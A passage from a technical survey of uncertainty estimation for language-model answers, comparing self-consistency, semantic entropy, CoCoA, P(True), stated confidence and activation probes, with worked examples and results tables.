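| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 | 0.60 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Ten samples split into groups of 6, 3 and 1 have the same majority share as ten split into groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so a self-consistency filter must release both answers or neither. An entropy filter with a threshold of 1 nat releases the first and withholds the second. A 5–5 split has lower entropy than either, so the entropy filter ranks it as safer, although only half of the samples support the released answer.

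Entropy can do better than majority share only if scattered minority answers are a sign that the majority answer is less reliable than its share suggests. If each answer's share equalled its chance of being correct, the majority answer would be wrong 40% of the time in both cases with a group of six, and 50% of the time in the 5–5 split. Majority share would then order the cases correctly and entropy would not. One result that favours the simpler idea comes from *CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025), which found that the average similarity between the samples and the released answer reliably outperformed scores that average over all pairs of samples.

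### How an entailment model groups answers

Comparing short answers, such as numbers or option letters, requires only a parser that treats 26 and 26.00 as equal. For full sentences, Farquhar and colleagues use entailment, treating two answers as equivalent if each follows from the other. The test has to include the question, because "Paris" alone doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris", but it does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?"

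The algorithm compares each sample in turn with the first member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the sample joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one. The entailment judge can be a small model trained for language inference, such as DeBERTa, or a general model with a suitable prompt. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

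Grouping can go wrong in two ways. Splitting one meaning into several groups raises the entropy, so the filter withholds good answers. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some samples gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the samples formed two groups and the method flagged a correct answer. Merging different meanings lowers the entropy and lets wrong answers through. If the judge put the three Sydney samples in with Canberra, the entropy would drop from 0.90 to 0.33.

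Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, measured how much the grouping depends on its settings. They grouped candidate answers to questions about a passage by the similarity of their embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. A loose cutoff gave an average of 1.46 meanings per question, and on 66% of questions at least one group mixed an answer that matched the reference with one that didn't. A strict cutoff gave 3.22 meanings per question and mixed groups on 31% of questions. These rates overstate the errors in grouping. When they checked 40 mixed cases from a separate grouping by language-model judges, 31 were correct merges of answers with the same meaning but different strings, such as "Five" and "5".

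The choice of judge can matter more than the formula. In the same paper, on one set of samples from Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.71 with an entailment model and 0.65 with embeddings. On a multiple-choice test, the entailment version fell to 0.54, close to chance, while comparing the option letters gave 0.67. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, uses a different entailment model from some earlier implementations because the usual one would not run in its software environment. Two results reported for "semantic entropy" may therefore depend on different ways of grouping the samples.

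### Ambiguous questions: the 2023 study

Cole and colleagues compared likelihood with agreement on questions typed into Google, some clear and some that raters had judged ambiguous, such as "Where does the new fallout game take place?" Google's PaLM model answered from memory. For the ambiguous questions, it first wrote an interpretation and then answered it, and an answer counted as correct if it fitted any listed interpretation. The agreement score, which they call repetition, was the share of ten samples that exactly matched the greedy answer, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Coverage in the table is the largest share of questions the system could answer while staying at least 80% accurate. Flan-PaLM is PaLM trained further to follow instructions.

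| Questions and model | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, repetition | Coverage, likelihood | Coverage, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, PaLM | 0.843 | 0.830 | 44% | 45% |
| Ambiguous, PaLM | 0.731 | 0.821 | 17% | 26% |
| Clear, Flan-PaLM | 0.833 | 0.797 | 71% | 71% |
| Ambiguous, Flan-PaLM | 0.698 | 0.794 | 27% | 53% |

Using ten samples nearly doubled Flan-PaLM's coverage on ambiguous questions but helped very little on clear ones. Part of that gain may come from the set-up, because the written interpretations sometimes made the scored text longer. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that this confounds the likelihood score. A likelihood computed on the answer tokens alone might have done better.

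*Selectively Answering Visual Questions* (2024), a follow-up, applied the same kinds of score to questions about images. For text-only models that received captions in place of the images, likelihood did worse than the sampling scores by more than 10 points on most measures. For models that could process the images directly, no kind of score was clearly best.

### The 2024 Nature study and later tests

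Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and a 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar and colleagues made it widely known. Farquhar and colleagues use it to detect errors they call confabulations, in which the answer is both wrong and arbitrary, so it changes with the random seed. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one.

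The study used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, search questions and school maths. Each dataset supplied 400 test questions, and the models answered in full sentences without a supporting passage. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) (the probability the model gives to its answer being true), 0.691 for entropy without grouping, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states.

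Comparisons with these baselines show that grouping answers by meaning improves an entropy score when the answers are full sentences. The baselines don't include majority share or the likelihood of the released answer, so the comparisons can't show whether semantic entropy beats the two simplest alternatives.

Semantic entropy has done less well in later tests that included likelihood. Vashurin and colleagues compared the scores on short-answer questions, multiple choice and maths. For all three models, the probability of the greedy answer had a higher prediction-rejection ratio than semantic entropy: 0.41 against 0.36 for Llama, 0.48 against 0.42 for Mistral and 0.48 against 0.44 for Falcon. Short answers have fewer alternative wordings, which probably explains much of the difference from the *Nature* result.

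The performance of semantic entropy also varies between models. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the same trivia dataset, and the AUROC ranged from 0.75 for Gemma to 0.88 for Llama.

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested the entropy of five extracted answers on larger commercial models, using 130 prompts. The AUROC was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.64 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o made few errors, so its 95% interval is wide, from 0.51 to 0.77. They conclude that grouping by meaning adds nothing on structured answers, but their version of semantic entropy groups answers by exact match. They note that this is functionally equivalent to their own score, so the two scores could hardly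 have differed.

AUROC was 0.68 on maths, 0.66 on multiple choice and 0.96 on prompts that set a formal rule, such as "write a sentence without digits". For the rule-following prompts, the "answer" extracted from each sample was whether the sample obeyed the rule. Anyone who can run that check can use it to filter the outputs directly, without an uncertainty score.

### Ties and coverages that no threshold reaches

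With five samples, the majority share can take five values and the entropy can take seven. With ten samples, the majority share can take ten values and the entropy about forty. The scores separate questions less finely than these counts suggest, because on easy datasets all samples agree on most questions, so those questions all have an entropy of zero.

Suppose the samples are unanimous on 60% of questions and 10% of those answers are wrong. The strictest threshold that releases any answers then gives 60% coverage and 10% risk. Releasing a random subset of the unanimous answers lowers coverage but leaves the expected risk at 10%. Weighting the groups by token probability doesn't help, because a single group has zero entropy whatever its weight.

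Manchingal and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared semantic entropy with a filter of their own. They fine-tuned five variants of a model, and their system answers only if the lowest probability any variant gives to an answer exceeds the highest probability any variant gives to a rival. On questions about a passage, the system answered 31–48% of prompts, depending on the model. The researchers then looked for a threshold that would give each of the other methods the same coverage. For semantic entropy, with 16 samples at a temperature of 0.8, none existed, because the score was zero on most prompts.

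They next replaced the passages with wrong ones, so that the text no longer supported an answer. The model answered 4–8% of these prompts under their rule, but still answered most of them under semantic entropy at its lowest attainable coverage. The comparison is partly unfair because semantic entropy started from a higher coverage. Breaking ties at random would have matched the coverage on the original prompts and reduced the number of corrupted prompts answered, but it would not have helped the score distinguish one unanimous answer from another.

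More samples break some ties. If the model gives an answer with probability 0.9, five samples all agree on it 59% of the time and ten samples 35% of the time. Raising the temperature also breaks ties by making the rarer answers more common. Where token probabilities are available, an operator can instead rank the unanimous answers by likelihood, which requires no extra samples.

### Noise and cost

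Small samples are noisy as well as coarse. If an answer's true share is 0.6, the share among ten samples will be 0.4 or less in about one run out of six, and 0.8 or more about as often. The same question can therefore pass the filter in one run and fail it in the next.

Sampling also wastes computation on duplicates, which made up 30–50% of the samples for short trivia answers in Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, replaces sampling with beam search, which extends the most probable partial answers in parallel and ends with a beam of K different answers. Each answer is weighted by its probability, and repeated runs give the same score. The method needs token probabilities and ignores every answer outside the beam. Fadeeva and colleagues proved that its estimate is more accurate than the average sampling estimate if the beam holds more than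 1 − 1/(2√K) of the total probability, or 84% for ten answers. Only 23% of their trivia questions met this condition, but it is stricter than necessary, and beam search consistently improved the scores on six question-answering datasets.

Sampling K answers means generating about K times as much text as for one answer, though the system can process a long prompt once and reuse the result. Grouping the answers then requires comparing them in pairs, with each comparison run in both directions. Ten samples take nine comparisons if they all agree and up to 45 if they all differ. On a single graphics processor, Manchingal and colleagues needed two to three seconds per question for semantic entropy with 16 short samples.

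Fewer samples may be enough. On Cole and colleagues' ambiguous set, the AUROC of repetition rose from 0.77 with three samples to 0.80 with five, 0.815 with eight and 0.82 with ten. Repetition beat likelihood on that set with only three samples, but on the clear questions it did not do so even with ten. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that takes much less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) removes sampling at answer time by training a small classifier to predict the entropy from the model's internal states.

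### Text with no majority answer

If a model samples ten biographies of the same person, none will entail another, so each sample forms its own group and the entropy is always at its maximum. Regenerating the text sentence by sentence doesn't solve this, because a new sentence may describe the person's family where the original described their career.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore split a biography into factual claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model answered each question three times, and the claim's score was the semantic entropy of those answers and the claim itself, averaged over the questions. They tested this on 150 hand-labelled claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-documented people. The method had a higher AUROC than a version of P(True) adapted to long text. It also gave more accurate results until the filter had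 rejected 20% of the claims, after which P(True) was slightly more accurate. The method turns one paragraph into dozens of short questions and samples several answers to each.

Summaries and stories are harder to score by agreement because many different versions can be equally good, so disagreement among samples is only weak evidence of error. The same is true of questions with several valid answers.

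### Combining agreement with likelihood

Likelihood distinguishes between answers that have the same majority share, and agreement corrects for probability spread over different wordings. Two well-known methods combine them.

SAR, which Jinhao Duan and colleagues published in 2024, weights tokens as TokenSAR does (see the previous section), then raises each sample's probability by adding the other samples' probabilities in proportion to their similarity to it. In the earlier example, the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.4 and three wordings of Canberra 0.2 each. Ignoring a scaling constant, each Canberra wording would rise to 0.6 and "Sydney" would stay at 0.4. SAR averages the negative logarithms of these adjusted probabilities over the samples, so, like semantic entropy, it scores the question rather than a particular answer.

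CoCoA scores the answer that the system will release. Vashurin and colleagues take the zero-one penalty from the case for G-NLL and replace it with 1 − s, where s is the similarity in meaning between a new sample and the released answer y\*. The expected penalty is then the average dissimilarity between the samples and the answer. CoCoA multiplies a likelihood score by this average:

−log p(y\*) × (1/K) Σ (1 − s(y\*, yᵢ)).

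Suppose four of ten samples disagree with the released answer, so the average dissimilarity is 0.4. If the answer has probability 0.2, the score is −ln(0.2) × 0.4 = 0.64. If it has probability 0.02, the score is 1.56. The product therefore separates answers that a self-consistency filter would treat alike. But if every sample is identical to the answer, the dissimilarity is zero, so the score is zero whatever the answer's probability. Adding the two factors would avoid this, but a sum performed worse overall in the paper's tests.

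The table gives prediction-rejection ratios for greedy answers from the Llama model, calculated up to a rejection rate of 50%.

| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Degree matrix | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| SAR | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| CoCoA with sequence probability | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

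CoCoA improved on sequence probability in all three tasks, including with the Mistral and Falcon models. The gain on question answering, 0.04, is modest given the extra samples required. On summaries, agreement-based scores were almost useless alone, and most of CoCoA's performance came from the likelihood. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* also found CoCoA the most reliable overall, compared with sequence probability, sample agreement and the model's stated confidence. It tested one open model on four question-answering tasks.

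Vashurin and colleagues expect CoCoA to be weaker on mathematics, where two solutions can look nearly identical but reach different results, and a general similarity measure misses the disagreement. They also propose CoCoA Light, a version that takes less compute to run. It uses a small model trained to predict the average dissimilarity from the main model's internal state. Training requires sampled answers to a set of questions but no labels, and afterwards the filter needs only the greedy answer. They report a negligible loss of performance.

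## Self-assessment and trained correctness predictors

If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, that answer passes any filter based on agreement, so catching the error takes other evidence. A filter can prompt the model to judge whether its answer is correct, then use either the probability of the reply "True" or a confidence score the model writes. It can also use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute while processing text.

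| Score | Access needed | Labelled answers needed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Probabilities of "True" and "False" | None to rank answers, a few hundred to calibrate | One short pass per answer |
| Stated confidence | Text only | None to rank answers, a few hundred to calibrate | One short reply per answer |
| Probe | Activations, so usually an open-weight model | Hundreds or thousands | Almost none |

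### P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. After the model has answered, a second prompt shows it the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The model doesn't have to write a reply. The filter only needs the logits of "True" and "False" as the next token, where a logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. With z for the difference between the two logits,

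P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This equals the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". A difference of 0 gives 0.5 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

Many vocabularies have separate tokens for "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a leading space. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) adds up the probabilities of all such variants before comparing "True" with "False". An interface that returns only the few most probable tokens may omit every variant of one answer.

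Kadavath and colleagues tested pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding graded examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking it to judge one of them helped considerably on short answers, but less on code and maths solutions.

Models have trouble judging their own answers because they tend to produce wrong answers that they also rate as plausible. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares models' confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own and when it is presented as the user's. Confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's, and the gap was widest for some wrong answers, which received almost no confidence as the user's and up to 60% as the model's.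 Filtering might therefore work better if the answer is attributed to the user, though in general the paper found little difference in confidence between correct and incorrect answers.

P(True)'s advantage over likelihood depends heavily on the model. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared them on TruthfulQA, questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. For PaLM-2, a version of P(True) had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.50 for length-normalized likelihood. For GPT-3 the figures were 0.48 and 0.42, both worse than chance. Showing PaLM-2 the other sampled answers lowered its AUROC to 0.69, so this technique, which helped in Kadavath and colleagues' work, doesn't always help.

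Phalod found a similar split among smaller models on multiple-choice questions. On school science questions, P(True) raised the AUROC of Qwen-7B from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, it lowered the AUROC of TinyLlama from 0.562 to 0.363, and that of a small model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 0.614 to 0.494. Rewording the question as an audit raised another model's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. The baseline in these comparisons was length-normalized likelihood. The unnormalized version was often stronger, so the extra pass would offer less improvement over it. An operator has to test P(True) with the exact model and prompt that the filter will use.

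Training can replace the search for a good prompt wording. In *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023) kept the model fixed and used answers labelled correct or wrong to train a "soft prompt", a set of vectors that takes the place of words. Combining the resulting score with likelihood raised the AUROC on questions about a passage from 0.75 to 0.80.

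A model can also assess itself before it answers. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, ask the model whether it can answer the question accurately and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. This avoids generating answers that the filter would withhold, but the score is weak. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.65 on trivia and 0.53 on school maths.

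### Recalibrating P(True)

Anyone who wants to compare P(True) directly with the threshold τ from the answer-or-abstain rule needs it to be calibrated. Logistic recalibration replaces z with a rescaled version:

p̂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αz + β))).

The constants α and β come from a logistic regression on answers whose correctness is known. Suppose the regression gives α = 0.5 and β = −1. Recalibration then lowers P(True) for an answer with z = 4 from 0.98 to 0.73, so a filter with τ = 0.85 would release the answer before recalibration but withhold it afterward. Recalibration doesn't change the ranking of answers, so its only effect on the filter is to move the cutoff on z, here from 1.73 to 5.47.

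Terven and colleagues fitted the two constants on 500 trivia answers from Qwen3-14B. On new trivia questions, the Brier score improved from 0.314 to 0.189 while AUROC stayed at 0.779. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, coverage fell from 71.0% to 20.2% and selective risk from 35.7% to 23.0%. Raw P(True) had been far too high, and after correction it almost never reached 0.85, so at that threshold the recalibrated filter released only two of 2,000 answers, both correct.

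More labels would not have helped. When Terven and colleagues refitted the rescaling with 8,000 additional labelled answers, the results hardly changed. (A selector that they trained on the same labels did better.)

The rescaling also failed to carry over to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. At τ = 0.65, a calibrated filter should release answers with a risk of at most 35%, but the actual risk was 63%. The true figure is probably lower, because exact-match grading rejected some valid answers. But the ranking was also poor, with an AUROC of 0.648.

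### Confidence stated in words

The filter can instead prompt the model to write the probability that its answer is correct. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) does this in a typical way: a follow-up message requests only a number between 0 and 1, and a script extracts it from the reply. The paper excludes replies without a usable number from its results. A deployed filter must still handle the corresponding answers, and withholding them is the cautious choice.

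Asking a model to state its confidence works with any model that returns text, including commercial reasoning models that supply no token probabilities. For reasoning models, *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before the working estimates whether the model will solve the problem, while confidence stated after the answer estimates whether that particular answer is correct. A filter on finished answers should therefore use the confidence stated after the answer.

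Stated confidence often takes only a few values, nearly all of them high. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 long answers to science and maths questions from up to 20 open models. For instruction-tuned models, the calibration plots showed no relation between stated confidence and accuracy. Reasoning models did slightly better, most noticeably OpenAI's gpt-oss models on difficult science questions. Of the four scores studied, which included P(True), only agreement among final answers was well calibrated. The study concentrated on calibration, so it doesn't show which score would filter best.

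Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what a model's stated confidence measures. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. It later received its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". In four models without reasoning, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the probability of the answer token. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, rated its confidence at 100 for over 98% of its answers on one benchmark, so a threshold on stated confidence could separate very few of them from the rest.

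Kumaran then tested four reasoning models on four benchmarks. In 15 of the 16 combinations, stated confidence predicted the model's later choice better than it predicted correctness, and the median gap in AUROC was 0.16. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how likely the model is to stand by its answer.

A noisy estimate of correctness could produce the same gap if the model abstained whenever the estimate was low. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence explained by the answer-token probability. In the models without reasoning, what remained still predicted whether the model later abstained (median AUROC 0.64), but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This is good evidence for Kumaran's reading of those models, but weaker evidence for reasoning models, because the probability of one answer token reflects little of the uncertainty in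 their reasoning.

For the same reason, stated confidence is relatively more useful in reasoning models. It predicted correctness better than the answer-token probability in four of the seven combinations where both were available. It was still a modest predictor, with an AUROC that never exceeded 0.77 in Kumaran's tests. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that longer reasoning may also inflate stated confidence.

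Recalibration has the same limits here as with P(True). *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) recalibrated the confidence that AI agents stated at each step of a task. Calibration improved greatly, but AUROC changed by only 0.01, and the recalibrated confidence was barely more informative than always stating the average success rate. Training the model can do more. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained to state calibrated confidence gave low confidence to most of its errors, with no loss of reasoning accuracy.

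### How a probe works

A probe skips the model's replies and predicts correctness from its activations. To train one, a researcher has the model answer a set of questions, grades the answers, and saves the activations at a chosen layer and token. The simplest probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the activation vector h by a learned weight, adds a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

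p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))).

The model computes the activations anyway, so the trained probe adds almost no computation per answer. The probe works only for the model whose activations it was trained on, and it may need refitting if that model is trained further.

The choice of token determines what the probe can assess. A probe on the last token of the prompt can only estimate whether the model is likely to get the question right, because the model has not written anything yet. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) compared token choices on three question-answering datasets. A probe on the last token before the answer had a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.46, while one that averaged the activations over the answer's tokens reached 0.58.

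A probe on a model's activations may predict correctness no better than the model's outputs do. Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4's activations from just after it answered. One predicted the model's later choice to answer or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. The other predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66, about the same as a combination of stated confidence and token probability.

### Confidently wrong answers

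Phillips and colleagues tested whether a probe can catch errors that semantic entropy misses. They used Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B on TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions rewritten without answer options). They split 1,000 questions from each dataset into 700 for training the probe, 150 for setting thresholds and 150 for testing. A language model graded one low-temperature answer per question, and they computed semantic entropy from ten samples at a temperature of 1. The probe was a logistic regression on the last token before the answer.

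On TriviaQA, semantic entropy ranked Llama's answers better than the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.884 against 0.813. The probe did better on Qwen's answers, with 0.888 against 0.844. The test sets are small, and resampling the questions moved these figures by roughly 0.03, so the difference for Qwen is especially uncertain.

Many of Qwen's answers had zero entropy, and some of those were wrong. Phillips and colleagues call these errors "confidently wrong". An entropy filter cannot separate them from correct answers that also have zero entropy, which limits how far it can reduce risk. The probe gave the zero-entropy answers a range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

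A high AUROC can hide this floor. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Fifty correct answers and six wrong ones have zero entropy, and the other ten correct answers have lower entropy than the other 34 wrong ones. The AUROC is 0.91. The strictest filter releases the 56 zero-entropy answers, six of them wrong, for a risk of 10.7%. A looser threshold that also releases the other ten correct answers lowers the risk to 9.1%. No threshold does better, so the filter cannot meet a 5% risk target. AUROC counts all pairs of correct and incorrect answers equally, while meeting a strict target depends on the few errors among the most confident answers.

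To measure this kind of failure, Phillips and colleagues define target calibration error (TCE). For each target risk α between 5% and 30%, they choose the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate at or below α on the questions set aside for the purpose. They then apply that threshold to the test questions. TCE is the average absolute difference between the risk there and the target:

TCE = average over α of |test risk at the threshold chosen for α − α|.

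If targets of 5%, 10% and 20% led to test risks of 12%, 14% and 19%, the differences would be 7, 4 and 1 points, averaging to a TCE of 0.04. TCE penalizes a filter that is safer than its target as much as one that is riskier by the same amount. If a filter releases nothing, its risk is undefined, and the calculation uses the model's unfiltered error rate instead. TCE therefore penalizes total abstention heavily, even though no user sees an error.

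### Combining entropy with a probe

The proposed fix is a second logistic regression with two inputs, the entropy score and the probe's estimated probability of error. The table shows the results on TriviaQA.

| Model | AUROC: entropy | AUROC: probe | AUROC: combined | TCE: entropy | TCE: probe | TCE: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.041 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
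| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.077 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.215 | 0.074 | 0.057 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.029 |

Gemma gained most, with its TCE falling from 0.215 to 0.057. For Qwen, the combined score had the best AUROC in the table but a worse TCE than entropy alone. Ties can't explain the worse TCE, since the probe breaks them. Noise in the threshold probably contributed. If a filter releases 60 of the 150 questions used to set its threshold, each error changes the measured risk by 1.7 percentage points.

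Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combination generally improves on entropy-based scores. Their results support this well for sequence likelihood, which they include in that group. Adding the probe raised its AUROC in 10 of 12 model-dataset pairs. The support is much weaker for semantic entropy, because the combination had a lower AUROC than semantic entropy alone in seven of the 12 pairs and a worse TCE in seven.

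The results were poorest on MedicalQA, where the models answered only 17–23% of questions correctly. Averaged over the four models, adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered AUROC from 0.70 to 0.69 and worsened TCE from 0.41 to 0.49. Ministral did worst, and its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.63. Its probe alone had an AUROC of 0.57, so the combination mixed a useful score with one close to chance. Phillips and colleagues suggest that low accuracy makes the probe harder to calibrate. Ministral's probe also had only about 160 correct answers among its 700 training questions.

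They acknowledge that they tested only small models and short answers, and that larger models may fail differently. This weakens the specific numbers more than the argument about ties, which applies to any model that repeats its errors. The need for labels is a bigger practical obstacle, because each probe was trained and tested on questions from the same dataset. The regression that combined the scores also learned from the probe's outputs on its own training questions, where a probe looks better than it is, so the regression may have relied too much on the probe.

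### Probes on new datasets

An operator rarely has labelled answers to the questions that users will ask, and a correctness predictor can do worse on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. Kadavath and colleagues trained an early classifier, similar to the probe, to predict from the question whether the model would answer correctly, and fine-tuned the whole model along with it. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.86 on trivia but 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage. Adding those two tasks to the training data raised the last two figures to 0.88 and 0.85.

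Stacey and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes to measure the loss more systematically. The table gives prediction-rejection ratios for a probe on a middle layer, averaged over three short-answer datasets. All the probes in the table used the same amount of training data. The last row shows sequence probability, which needs no training.

| What the probe was trained on | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
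|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| A mix of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One other question-answering dataset | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Several datasets from a different task | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| No probe: sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.64 |

For Llama, the probe beat sequence probability only when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. For Gemma, the probe didn't beat sequence probability even then. On long answers, the Llama probe's score fell from 0.32 to 0.12 or less when the training and test datasets differed, but sequence probability was no better than chance, so there was no good alternative.

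The size of the loss depends partly on the grader. These figures come from an automatic measure of factual consistency. When a language model graded the answers instead, the performance of Llama's short-answer probe fell less, from 0.68 to between 0.31 and 0.55.

New probes trained on each dataset separately worked well, so the activations still contained information about correctness. The relation between activations and correctness had changed, so the old weights no longer fit. Design choices that hardly matter on familiar data can make probes transfer worse. Averaging over the answer's tokens and using only its last token gave almost the same result on the training dataset (0.58 and 0.57), but 0.25 and 0.09 after training on a different task. Probes on middle layers also transferred better than probes on the last layer.

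Stacey and colleagues therefore propose a score that relies on the probe for familiar questions and shifts towards sequence probability as the activations get further from those in the training data. With Llama's short answers, it scored 0.66 on the training dataset and never scored below sequence probability's 0.57 on the others. The current version must rank a whole test set at once, so a live filter would need stored answers to rank each new one against.

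## Synthetic tasks with one known correct answer

AUROC and risk-coverage curves depend on labels that mark each answer correct or wrong. On real tasks, people or automatic graders assign these labels and sometimes make mistakes. In a synthetic task, a program writes the question and computes the correct answer, so no judge is needed to label the model's answer.

Random labelling mistakes pull AUROC towards 0.5. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) calculated the size of this effect in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*. If half the answers are correct and a random fraction ε of the labels are wrong, a score with a true AUROC of A loses about ε(2A − 1) on average. With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect score measures 0.90, and scores with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 measure 0.74 and 0.66. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks. Mistakes correlated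 with a score can reverse the order, as when a grader and a likelihood score both favour short answers.

### Building the test

*RLVE* (2025), a collection of tasks for training language models, defines each task with an input template, a program that generates problems to fill it, and a program that verifies answers. A whole number sets the difficulty. In the sorting task, for example, a higher number gives a longer list.

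The generator must make sure each problem has exactly one answer. Arithmetic guarantees this, but a logic puzzle can have several solutions or none. The generator for *NOLLI* (2026), a set of English and Korean puzzles, discards any puzzle without a unique answer.

Filters can only be compared on a mixture of correct and wrong answers, so the difficulty of the task has to be set carefully. If the model gets everything right, AUROC is undefined. Puzzle size only roughly predicts how hard a model will find a puzzle, so *NOLLI* adjusts its generator until a reference model's accuracy falls within a target band. It also requires that accuracy to differ by at least 10 percentage points between adjacent difficulty levels. Someone testing a filter can do the same with the model they plan to deploy.

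A generator also supplies questions that the model cannot have memorized. *VeRA* (2026) uses a language model to turn an existing benchmark question into a program that produces new variants. Accuracy fell from 84.46% on the original AIME 2024 competition maths problems to 70.25% on the variants, and all 16 models did worse. The drop was half as large on AIME 2025, which had been in circulation for less time. A model may be confident in an answer because it has seen that answer before, so a confidence score can work better on old questions than on new ones.

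The last part is the answer format. The prompt tells the model to put its final answer between fixed delimiters, a technique called fencing. A script extracts the text between them, splits it into units at commas, spaces or line breaks, and compares each unit with the computed answer. Fencing excludes the model's working from the comparison, but an answer in the wrong format can still cause an extraction error. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this risk for their maths tests in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*.

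### Labelling a matrix product

Suppose the question asks for the product of a matrix with rows (2, 3) and (1, 4) and a matrix with rows (5, 1) and (2, 6). Each entry of the product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. The four entries are

2×5 + 3×2 = 16, 2×1 + 3×6 = 20, 1×5 + 4×2 = 13, 1×1 + 4×6 = 25.

The model answers with the rows (16, 20) and (13, 15).

| Unit | Computed answer | Model's answer | Label |
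|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, entry 1 | 16 | 16 | correct |
| Row 1, entry 2 | 20 | 20 | correct |
| Row 2, entry 1 | 13 | 13 | correct |
| Row 2, entry 2 | 25 | 15 | wrong |
| Row 1 | 16, 20 | 16, 20 | correct |
| Row 2 | 13, 25 | 13, 15 | wrong |

The model got three of the four entries and one of the two rows right, but the answer as a whole is wrong. Grading single characters would be too generous, because 15 would get credit for sharing a digit with 25. Each entry and each row also gets its own confidence score, computed from the probabilities of its tokens.

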